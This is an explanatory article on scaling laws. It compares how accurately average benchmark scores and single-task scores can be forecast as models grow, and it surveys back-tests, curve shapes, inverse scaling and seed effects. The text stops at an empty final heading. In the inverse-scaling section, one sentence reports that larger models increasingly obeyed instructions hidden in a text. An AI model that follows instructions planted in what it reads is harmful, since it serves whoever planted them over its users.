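# Average benchmark scores and single tasks: how predictably each improves as language models scale

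## What is being forecast, and what does averaging do to it?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these probabilities. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so developers usually train a series of small models first and use them to forecast how the large one will turn out. These forecasts tend to be accurate for quantities averaged over a lot of text or many tests, but they are often inaccurate for individual tests.

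### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For standard language models, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, or C ≈ 6ND. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

Pretraining loss measures a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that developers held out from training, so lower is better. For each token in that text, developers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. They then average the results over millions of predictions about every kind of text in the sample. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 13.5%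 (e^−2).

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or a test score, as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form for loss:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Natural text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute brings the loss below a floor, L∞. The exponent α sets how fast the excess over the floor shrinks. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the excess falls along a straight line, which makes the formula tempting to extrapolate.

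Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws of this kind, without a floor, to language models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, added the floor and gave parameters and data a term each:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), developers still base their pretraining forecasts on this version. The language-model fit gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, values that *Predict before you train* (2026) quotes beside its own fit for particle-physics models. If a developer splits every compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the two terms merge into a single power of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent as αβ/(α + β), which here is about 0.15.

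Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the excess loss by about 0.70. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 1.7 nats and that a small model sits 1.0 nat above it:

| Compute | Excess over the floor (nats) | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10× | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| 100× | 0.49 | 2.19 |
| 1,000× | 0.35 | 2.05 |

Halving the excess takes about 90 times the compute. The table also assumes that the developer uses the same training recipe throughout. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the best split between model size and training data at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, and notes that earlier models such as GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore reach different losses.

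### From items to an average score

Developers use tests to find out whether a model answers science questions correctly, because a loss of 2.05 nats, for example, doesn't show this. A test score has several layers.

An item is a single question or problem. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, includes an example from ARC-Easy, a collection of grade-school science questions. The model has to choose whether the Earth's core consists mainly of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. A task is a set of items scored together, usually by accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. ARC-Easy is a task, and so is three-digit addition. A suite is a collection of tasks, and its average score is the mean of the task scores, weighted equally unless stated otherwise.

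The chance level of a task is the score that guessing would earn. It depends on the number of answer choices, and tasks that routinely appear side by side differ in this, as they do in length:

| Task | What it asks for | Answer choices | Chance level | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes or no answers about a passage | 2 | 50% | 3,270 |
| Social IQa | judgments about everyday social situations | 3 | 33% | 1,954 |
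| HellaSwag | the most sensible continuation of a text | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 4 | 25% | 500 |
| MMLU | knowledge of 57 academic and professional subjects | 4 | 25% | 14,042 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |

When the model has to write out its own answer, as in addition, the chance level is close to zero.

An accuracy of 55% is thus barely better than guessing on BoolQ but much better than guessing on CommonsenseQA. Some suites correct for this before averaging. *SMELT* (2026), a study of model architectures, reports results on the 22-task suite DCLM Core after rescaling each accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is a perfect score. On that scale, 55% becomes 0.10 on BoolQ and 0.44 on CommonsenseQA.

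An average also depends on whether each task or each item gets equal weight. The documentation of a widely used testing tool, lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks*, gives the example of one subject with 200 questions and another with 50. Suppose a model scores 80% on the longer one and 40% on the shorter one. Weighting the subjects equally gives an average of 60%, while weighting the questions equally gives 72%, because the longer subject supplies four fifths of them. By default, the tool weights MMLU by item. If someone pooled all the items of the six tasks above, MMLU and HellaSwag would carry more than three quarters of the weight and OpenBookQA less than 2%, so a forecast of the pooled score would largely be a forecast of MMLU and HellaSwag.

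A score also depends on the testing procedure. Gu and colleagues collected published results for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion of ARC-Easy. The score was 60.2% in one source and 78.6% in another. The lower score comes from comparing the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. The higher score comes from showing the model all the answers, labeled with letters, and having it pick a letter. A forecast that doesn't specify the procedure could be right under one and wrong under the other for the same model.

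### Forecasts and their errors

To extrapolate is to extend a fitted curve beyond the data it was fitted to. Forecasters usually check an extrapolation with a back-test, in which they fit the curve to smaller or earlier models and compare its predictions with the results of larger or later models left out of the fit. In a careful example, *Skaling* (2026) fits formulas for loss to 302 training runs and holds out the largest models, the longest training runs at each remaining size, and seven further runs well beyond these limits on size and length, with up to 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens.

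Loss forecasts can be very accurate in back-tests. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits its formulas to 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters and checks them on 24 larger models. Two of the formulas predicted the larger models' loss with average errors of 0.79% and 1.34%. But the curve must have the right shape. In another test in the same paper, on the openly released Pythia models, a power law without a floor underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by half a nat. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula became less accurate as the compute gap between the fitted and held-out models widened.

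Those percentages are relative errors, meaning the gap between forecast and result divided by the result. For test scores, the absolute error is the gap itself, in percentage points. The same absolute error can be a large or small relative error, depending on the result. If the forecast is 3% and the result is 6%, the absolute error is 3 points and the relative error is 50%. If the forecast is 87% and the result is 90%, the absolute error is still 3 points, but the relative error is about 3%.

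Relative errors for loss also need care, because the denominator includes the floor, which stays fixed as compute grows. In the numerical example above, 1% of a loss of 2.05 nats is about 0.02 nats. The last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only about 0.14 nats, so a 1% error is about a seventh of that improvement.

### Smooth in general, abrupt in particular

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, contrasts the two kinds of forecast. In what it calls smooth general capability scaling, loss on a broad body of text falls predictably as developers scale up a model, and lower loss tends to go with better scores on many tasks, on average. In what it calls abrupt specific capability scaling, a particular ability stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then appears. The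 paper compares this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day because single data points can vary much more than broad averages. A footnote adds that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task.

Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 in eight sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute grew roughly in proportion to size, and loss followed a power law with only small deviations. Accuracy on addition, however, stayed below 1% for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, then reached 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A forecaster who extrapolated from the models below 6 billion would have predicted almost no correct answers from the largest model, an error of about 80 points.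 If addition had been one of 22 equally weighted tasks, the increase from 8% to 80% would have raised the average by little more than 3 points.

Ganguli and colleagues give two more examples, though neither is as clear. Google models that write short programs went from solving 6% of problems to 13% as they grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, a gain of 7 points in absolute terms and roughly a doubling in relative terms. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, close to the chance level of 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The Gopher series has a wide gap in sizes just below the largest model, so a steady climb could have produced the same figures. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, so if the score did jump, averaging alone does not guarantee a smooth curve.

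GPT-3's addition figures are now out of date. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three-digit sums and found accuracies between 98.5% and 100%. Their sums involved no carrying, which makes them easier than GPT-3's, but GPT-3 models of about that size could hardly add three-digit numbers at all. The size at which addition appeared evidently depended on how OpenAI trained that series, and it would have been a poor guide to the next series.

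Adding longer numbers remained hard for some time. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it then usually computed the sum with a short program. This gain required no further pretraining, so a curve fitted to training compute could not have predicted it.

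In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues could judge how often abrupt jumps occur only from their own experience. They thought these jumps affected a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare", and they called for a systematic study.

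## How much more predictable are averages than single tasks?

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 plotted accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks against model size. The average rose steadily with size when the prompt contained no worked examples, and faster when it contained a few. Scores on single tasks rose much less evenly, most clearly in three-digit addition. But OpenAI drew all these curves after training all eight models, so even a smooth curve doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the larger models' scores from those of the smaller ones. Testing that requires a back-test, which fits a curve to the smaller models' scores and compares its predictions with the larger models' actual scores.

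### A back-test with both kinds of forecast

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) forecast both average performance and performance on several single tasks for the same large models. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the public text collections C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They varied the number of training tokens per parameter (M) from 5 to 640. Developers often over-train, meaning they go well beyond the optimal ratio of about 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one.

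The forecast has three steps. The first goes from compute to loss:

L(C, M) = E + (a · M^η + b · M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, rewritten on the assumption that parameters and data have the same exponent. The exponent η doesn't depend on M, so over-training changes how far a model is above the floor, E, but not how fast that gap shrinks with compute. Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small models, the largest with 411 million parameters.

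The second step goes from loss to the average score:

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

Err is 1 minus the average accuracy over 17 equally weighted tasks. ε is the error rate of a model whose loss is very high. As loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops below ε. Gadre and colleagues used the same five models for this fit, plus a sixth with 1.4 billion parameters.

The third step chains the two formulas. For models trained on C4, the fitted values are ε = 0.850, k = 2.08 and γ = 0.756. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens, which took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations. The first formula gives it a loss of 2.29 nats, and the second turns this into an average error:

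0.850 − 2.08 · exp(−0.756 × 2.29) ≈ 0.482

The curve predicts that the model will get about 48% of the answers wrong on these 17 tasks, compared with about 81% for guessing. It puts the largest model in the fit, which has 1.4 billion parameters, at about 57%, so the predicted improvement over that model is about 9 points.

The six fitted models together used a twentieth of the target's compute. They took roughly 1,000 hours on an A100, a common data-center chip, compared with 17,000 for the target.

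### The size of the gap

Gadre and colleagues report forecast errors for four single tasks and for the average. In LAMBADA, one of these tasks, the model must predict the last word of a passage. All figures are relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Training text | 17-task average | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 79.58% | 28.96% | 16.80% | 15.01% |
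| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.73% | 5.21% | 8.44% | 14.39% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 81.96% | 26.06% | 1.92% | 16.55% |

The median of the twelve single-task prediction errors is about 17%, while the largest of the three errors for averages is less than 3%. The error for the average is smaller than the error for the single task in the same row in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with OpenBookQA for RefinedWeb the exception.

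These percentages are fractions of the error rate. In percentage points, the forecast of the C4 average was off by about 0.07 (0.14% of an average error of 48%). The forecast of the RefinedWeb average was off by about 1.4 points, roughly a sixth of the improvement that the fitted curve predicts between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models. If the C4 model got between 30% and 50% of HellaSwag items wrong, the relative error of 79.58% comes to between 24 and 40 points, which makes that forecast worthless for most uses.

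When scores are high, relative error is also larger if it is calculated from error rates instead of accuracies. In the earlier example, where the forecast was 87% and the result was 90%, the relative error is about 3% using accuracies but 30% using error rates (13% forecast, 10% actual). A large relative error in the table can therefore be a moderate miss in points if the model does well on the task. The HellaSwag forecasts for C4 and RefinedWeb would be moderate misses only if those models got nearly everything right, which is very unlikely at this size.

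The two smallest errors in the table, for C4 and RedPajama, are partly luck. One of the 17 tasks, Novel Concepts from BIG-bench, has only 32 items. One more or one fewer correct answer on it changes the 17-task average by 0.18 points, which is more than either error. For RedPajama, the loss forecast was also off by 0.7%. On the fitted curve, this alone shifts the forecast of average error by almost half a point, yet the final forecast missed by only about 0.02 points. The errors in the loss forecast and the fitted curve must therefore have nearly offset each other.

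A miss of 1 to 2 points probably better reflects what the method can do. In the same study, the forecast of the average for another model, with 1.4 billion parameters and over-trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, had a relative error of 3.6%, which supports this. That is still accurate enough to be useful. When Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine largest models by the average error they had forecast for each, the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual one.

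### What the result depends on

Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks and kept those on which at least one of their models with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. This was a reasonable way to measure signal rather than noise, but it means that every task in the average had already started to improve at small scale. A task like three-digit addition in GPT-3, where accuracy stayed flat at first and then rose steeply, would have been excluded.

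The selection matters less than one might fear. With all 46 tasks in the average, the relative error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models stayed below 3%. It also stayed below 10% as the authors raised the threshold and dropped more and more tasks, and rose sharply only when they required 40 points above chance. Including all 46 tasks isn't a severe test either, however. Some of the additional tasks, such as MMLU, stay close to chance at these sizes, and a score that hardly moves is easy to forecast. (A later re-analysis looks at the shapes of all 46 curves one by one.)

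The average also counts HellaSwag twice, once without worked examples in the prompt and once with ten. The table of errors includes OpenBookQA, which is not one of the 17 tasks in the average.

A more serious weakness is how much the forecasts depend on one model. Gadre and colleagues repeated them without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the second fit:

| Training text | 17-task average | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | LAMBADA |
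|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.42% | 61.79% | 0.92% | 96.16% | 2.04% |
| RedPajama | 10.64% | 30.98% | 8.13% | 7.56% | 11.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 15.79% | 6.52% | 15.39% | 6.79% | 6.26% |

For RedPajama, the error of the average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, or from 0.02 points to about 5. For RefinedWeb, it rose from 2.94% to 15.79%, which is higher than the error for any of the four single tasks in that row. Across the table, the average now has a lower error than the single task in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

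Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model made the forecast much harder. That model accounted for almost nine tenths of the compute behind the original fit. Without it, the target took about 280 times as much compute to train as the largest fitted model, up from about 24 times. So the averages were very predictable over a 24-fold jump in compute, but much less reliably so over a 280-fold jump.

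On single tasks, by contrast, removing the most informative model made eight of the twelve errors smaller. Some errors changed enormously. The HellaSwag error for RefinedWeb fell from 81.96% to 6.52%, while the OpenBookQA error for C4 rose from 16.80% to 96.16%. More information should generally improve a forecast, so the fact that it so often made these forecasts worse suggests that five or six models are too few to pin down a curve with three free parameters for a single task. The exact figure of 79.58% for HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence about HellaSwag itself, because slightly different small models could give a very different number.

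Loss is not always predictable either. Models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. For models trained on C4, a dataset filtered for English, forecasts of loss were often poor on computer code, although they were good on German text.

The second formula also needs a separate fit for each training text. On the fitted curves, the C4 model has a loss of 2.29 nats and an average error of 48.2%, while the RefinedWeb model has a higher loss, 2.42 nats, but a lower average error, 46.5%. Choosing between them by loss alone would mean picking the model with the worse average score. All losses here are measured on C4 text, which favors the model trained on it. Gadre and colleagues didn't test models after the further training that turns them into assistants, and they left accurate forecasts of single tasks to future work.

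### A back-test on models from many developers

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tests the same idea under less controlled conditions. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, collected BIG-Bench and MMLU scores for existing models instead of training its own. The models cover 11 architectures in 36 sizes and span five orders of magnitude of compute.

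Epoch AI first used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. To put all the models on one scale, it then converted each loss into the compute an optimally trained model would need to reach it. It fitted a sigmoid from this scaled compute to the benchmark score, since an S-shaped curve suits a score that starts near chance, climbs and then flattens towards a maximum. For the back-test, Epoch AI held out the models at the upper end of the compute scale and forecast their scores from the rest.

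Over a tenfold increase in compute, Epoch AI's forecasts of aggregate scores missed by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew gradually the further ahead it forecast. This is several times the error for averages found by Gadre and colleagues, who extrapolated even further. Much of the difference is probably because the models Epoch AI studied had different architectures and training sets, and it had to estimate their losses rather than measure them on a common text. Anyone outside the leading companies forecasting the next generation of models is in much the same position, so 6 points may be the more realistic figure for public forecasts.

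The compute needed to reach a given score is quite uncertain. In June 2023, Epoch AI extrapolated that BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, which it treated as human level, at about 6 × 10^25 operations of scaled compute. It estimated that a 90% chance of reaching that level could require up to 5 × 10^26 operations, about eight times as many.

Prediction errors varied much more for single BIG-Bench tasks. Epoch AI could predict more than half of them with under 10% error, but a minority had far larger errors, and multiple-choice tasks were especially common in that minority. The single-task forecasts were still clearly better than chance, and better than assuming that a task would stay at its previous average. Epoch AI also argues that some earlier studies found single tasks unpredictable because they looked at too few models to see the trends.

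On this evidence, performance on most single tasks is at least somewhat predictable, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which tasks will be the exceptions.

Epoch AI concluded that broad capabilities are predictable with scale once some progress is visible, and that this supports a view of AI development centered on scaling. If all the models in the fit score near the bottom of the S-curve, the data hardly constrain where the steep part begins. The condition applies to both aggregates and single tasks, but an aggregate meets it sooner because some of its tasks will have started to improve while others are still flat. Gadre and colleagues' rule of 10 points above chance ensures that the condition is met by selecting only tasks that already show progress.

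### Newer results

Work since 2024 mostly confirms the pattern, with one notable disagreement. Large errors are still common when standard methods forecast single benchmarks. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers several model families, the median error of standard forecasts for the largest model was 21 percentage points. The median error was 4.3 points with the paper's own method, which gives the smaller models hints so that their scores rise above zero.

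*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also forecasts an average accurately. It predicted a score of 0.3837 on CORE, a 22-task suite that corrects for chance, and the actual score was 0.3865, a relative error of 0.7%. Unlike Gadre and colleagues' method, this one forecasts 17 tasks separately, each with its own loss curve and S-curve, then averages the results and rescales them to the full suite. An accurate forecast of an average can therefore come from single-task forecasts as well as from one curve fitted directly to the average.

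The pattern also extends beyond pretraining. *EdgeBench* (2026) studies how AI systems learn from real-world environments. Its curves for single tasks are often jagged, but the average over tasks is much smoother, and an S-curve fits the average better as more tasks are included. This result shows how well the curve fits, not how well it forecasts held-out results.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) found that some single tasks were easier to predict than averages, and that their scores also fluctuated less. The paper forecasts a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, its averages for groups of knowledge, mathematics and code tasks, and its average across all tasks. It recommends that developers sometimes use a single task instead of an average, if that task represents the ability they care about.

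This conflicts with Gadre and colleagues' result less than it seems to. An average over 30 tasks can easily be more predictable than most of those tasks and still less predictable than the best few. Their four single tasks can't show how predictable the best few are, but *Signal and Noise* does. A developer who can choose which task to forecast may do as well with a carefully chosen task as with an average, but someone who needs to know about one particular ability can't choose the task.

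### Which comparisons are like for like

Within one row of Gadre and colleagues' tables, the comparison is close to fair because the average and each single task share the same target model, training text, fitted models and measure of error. The denominators still differ, since each task has its own error rate. Four tasks are also a small sample, and the errors for the other tasks in the average could be larger or smaller. The table doesn't establish why the average did better. Gadre and colleagues fitted the average with its own curve instead of averaging the single-task forecasts, so its smaller error may not come from misses on single tasks cancelling out.

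Epoch AI's comparison is looser. For BIG-Bench, it compares the aggregate score on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of difficult tasks, with single tasks from all of BIG-Bench, so the two sets of tasks differ. The headline figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 6 points are a mean error for aggregates, while "more than half under 10%" only puts a limit on the median error for single tasks and doesn't show how large the biggest errors were. If the 10% means percentage points, the median error for single tasks may be not much larger than the mean error for aggregates, and most of the gap would come from the single tasks with large errors.

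Comparing figures from different studies is even riskier. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports a mean error of 1.99% on 66 single tasks, 44% lower than standard logistic fits, which implies an error of about 3.6% for those fits. Even 3.6% is smaller than Epoch AI's 6 points for aggregates, and far smaller than the 21 points for single benchmarks in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* forecasts the rest of a training run after observing its beginning, including the model's early scores on the same tasks. This is much easier than forecasting a larger model from smaller ones. How far ahead a forecast goes and what data it uses can evidently matter as much as whether it predicts an average or a single task.

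## What do the curves of single tasks look like?

Gadre and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to every task. This works only if a task's scores follow such a curve, and many tasks' scores don't. Scores on many tasks improve with scale, but on others they get worse, or get worse at first and then recover. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes this variety of shapes as a major obstacle to extrapolation.

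### Six shapes in 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to Gadre and colleagues' results and examined all 46 tasks one by one. They plotted the models' accuracy on each task against their loss, then sorted the plots into six classes:

| Class | What accuracy does as loss falls |
|---|---|
| predictable | rises, without much scatter around the trend |
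| noisy | rises, but with a lot of scatter |
| breakthrough | starts flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |
| nonmonotonic | switches between rising and falling |
| inverse | falls |
| trendless | stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 belong to the remaining five classes, which the text doesn't count separately. They include popular tests such as CommonsenseQA. (The 18 predictable tasks are not necessarily the 17 in Gadre and colleagues' average.)

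Lourie and colleagues call predictable scaling "linear", but the curve need not be straight on a plot of accuracy against loss. It only has to become straight after a suitable transformation of the two quantities:

f(score) = a · g(loss) + b

In Gadre and colleagues' formula, for example, the error rate is a linear function of g = exp(−γL). Lourie and colleagues fitted this formula to every task and reported R², the share of the variation in scores that the curve accounts for. But they defined the classes in words and judged the plots by eye, with no minimum R² for a task to count as predictable. They argued that researchers could disagree about formal criteria too. Another reader might well draw the line between "predictable" and "noisy" at a different amount of scatter and reclassify a few tasks, so the 39% is best taken as a rough figure.

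Lourie and colleagues didn't back-test their fits, so "predictable" only means that the curve looks regular in hindsight. Breakthrough tasks can look regular in hindsight too. In the preprint, they described these tasks as better fitted by a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI used. Counting S-curves as regular would therefore give more than 18 regular tasks, although S-curves are hard to extrapolate from their flat part.

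Epoch AI could predict performance on more than half of BIG-bench tasks with under 10% error. This doesn't contradict the 39%, because the two figures measure different things. A task with no trend is still easy to predict if its scores stay close to chance.

### Two numbers for the shape of a curve

BIG-bench describes each task's curve with two numbers, linearity and breakthroughness, instead of relying on judgment by eye. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also uses these measures. BIG-bench consists of 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of those authors.

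Both start from the scores of a series of models, ordered by size. The overall improvement, I, is the gap between the highest and the lowest score. It has a minus sign if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest. The steps are the changes from each model to the next:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One very large step raises the mean of the squared steps a lot, which lowers linearity. It hardly affects the median, so a single jump among tiny steps gives a very high breakthroughness. Some invented scores for five models show how this works:

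| Shape | Scores (%) | I | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady rise | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| jump | 10, 11, 12, 13, 50 | 40 | 2.2 | 40.0 |
| zigzag | 10, 30, 15, 45, 50 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| steady fall | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | −40 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Linearity is almost the same for the jump and the zigzag, so only breakthroughness separates them. Neither measure depends on the size of the improvement. Scores of 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 14% also give a breakthroughness of 40, although the total rise is only 4 points, or four questions on a 100-item test. A high breakthroughness can therefore come from a flat curve with one lucky result at the end.

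*Artificial Scientific Discovery* reports that in BIG-bench, tasks that mainly require knowledge or memorization improved gradually and predictably. Breakthroughs were typical of tasks with several steps or components, and of tasks with brittle metrics, such as those that give no credit for an almost correct answer. GPT-3's three-digit addition has both features, since it takes several steps and the model scores only if every digit is right.

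*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots accuracy on 12 tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern against perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. Accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually, while accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8, or a loss of about 2.1 nats. The steep rise is expected, because the breakthrough tasks were picked for their jumps. Across 74 BIG-bench tasks, accuracy tracked perplexity for models of different sizes, which suggests that a breakthrough depends more on reaching a particular loss than on having a particular number of parameters.

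### Scores that fall as models grow

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Of 99 entries, 11 won prizes. The results show that a clear trend can be badly misleading, but not how common inverse scaling is, because contestants searched for such tasks.

One winning task, Modus Tollens, tests a simple rule of logic. The model reads that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It then has to say whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. The correct answer is yes. In every series of models that the organizers tested for the contest, accuracy started high and fell sharply as the models grew, typically from near 100% to near 0%. Extrapolating this trend would have put the next, larger model near 0% too, but GPT-4, which OpenAI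 released in 2023, got almost every item right.

The small models probably scored high mostly because they tended to say "yes", not because they used logic. "Yes" is the correct answer to all 1,236 items, so a model with this tendency scores close to 100%, and one that tends to say "no" scores close to 0%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the larger models had picked up a common human mistake from their training text. If so, the curve shows a change from one bias to another, followed by actual reasoning in GPT-4.

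Many of the other winning tasks reversed as well. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all 11 on PaLM, a series of Google models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. With a single worked example in the prompt, the curves for the four worsening tasks became flat or U-shaped.

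They suggest, but didn't test, that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. In one of the winning tasks, for example, the model has to say what a beagle is *not* a type of. A small model guesses, a medium-sized model answers "dog" because it has learned that a beagle is a dog, and a large model also takes account of the "not". The medium-sized model therefore does worst.

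Models can still do badly on a task after their scores recover. On several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and GPT-4 remained below chance on Memo Trap, which asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending. Scores can also rise and then fall. On a task that requires ignoring instructions hidden in a text, models improved up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

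### One task, several shapes

The shape of a curve is not a fixed property of the task. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained to study the choice of training data. From DataDecide they took 200 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The two studies have ten tasks in common, and Lourie and colleagues describe three whose curves differ clearly:

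| Task | Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | nonmonotonic | clean, predictable trend |
| BoolQ | visible trend | trendless |
| MMLU | rising | rising, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

Gadre and colleagues' testing tool used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer choices. The studies also differ in their prompts, the number of worked examples and the design of the models, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference changed the shape of the curve. BoolQ shows no trend in DataDecide because the models there cover too narrow a range of loss, while Gadre and colleagues' models cover a wider one. Other tasks may also look trendless only because the range of models tested is too narrow.

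Even the text on which researchers measure loss can change how models compare on a task. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test with conversational questions about a passage. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models did so when it was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with loss measured on C4 text, but the C4 models looked much better with loss measured on code.

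Both comparisons use the same models and scores, and only the models' positions along the loss axis change. C4 is filtered English text, so models trained on it are probably worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest. A C4 model with the same loss on code as a RedPajama model is therefore likely to be better at English. Someone who used one of these plots to choose training data could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

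Keeping the training data fixed avoids this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie also co-wrote, relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures differ. Different models should therefore fall on the same curve for a task, though that curve may still have an odd shape.

The paper also identifies one reason small models scatter around such curves. They are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than expected for its compute, so it falls off the trend in any plot against compute.

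A model's score on a single task can also depend on its random seed, a number that determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of its training data. Most scaling studies train only one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models per size to count or add, using different seeds. In the addition experiment, the models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing.

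Training one model per size gives one result from each of these distributions. If the results move from the low cluster to the high one as size increases, the curve looks like a breakthrough. If they all come from a gradually improving cluster, it looks smooth. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve for the counting task, using the same training data and settings. The share of successful models mostly grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

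Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and continued training each version on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the 80 models scored almost 0% on MMLU because they didn't answer in the required format, while the others reached 25% or more. Yet their training losses formed a single smooth cluster. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the models scored around chance or better. Near a threshold like this one, equal loss evidently doesn't guarantee equal capability, even with the same data. Because they modified a finished model instead of pretraining 80 new ones, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

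### Does one gain predict the next?

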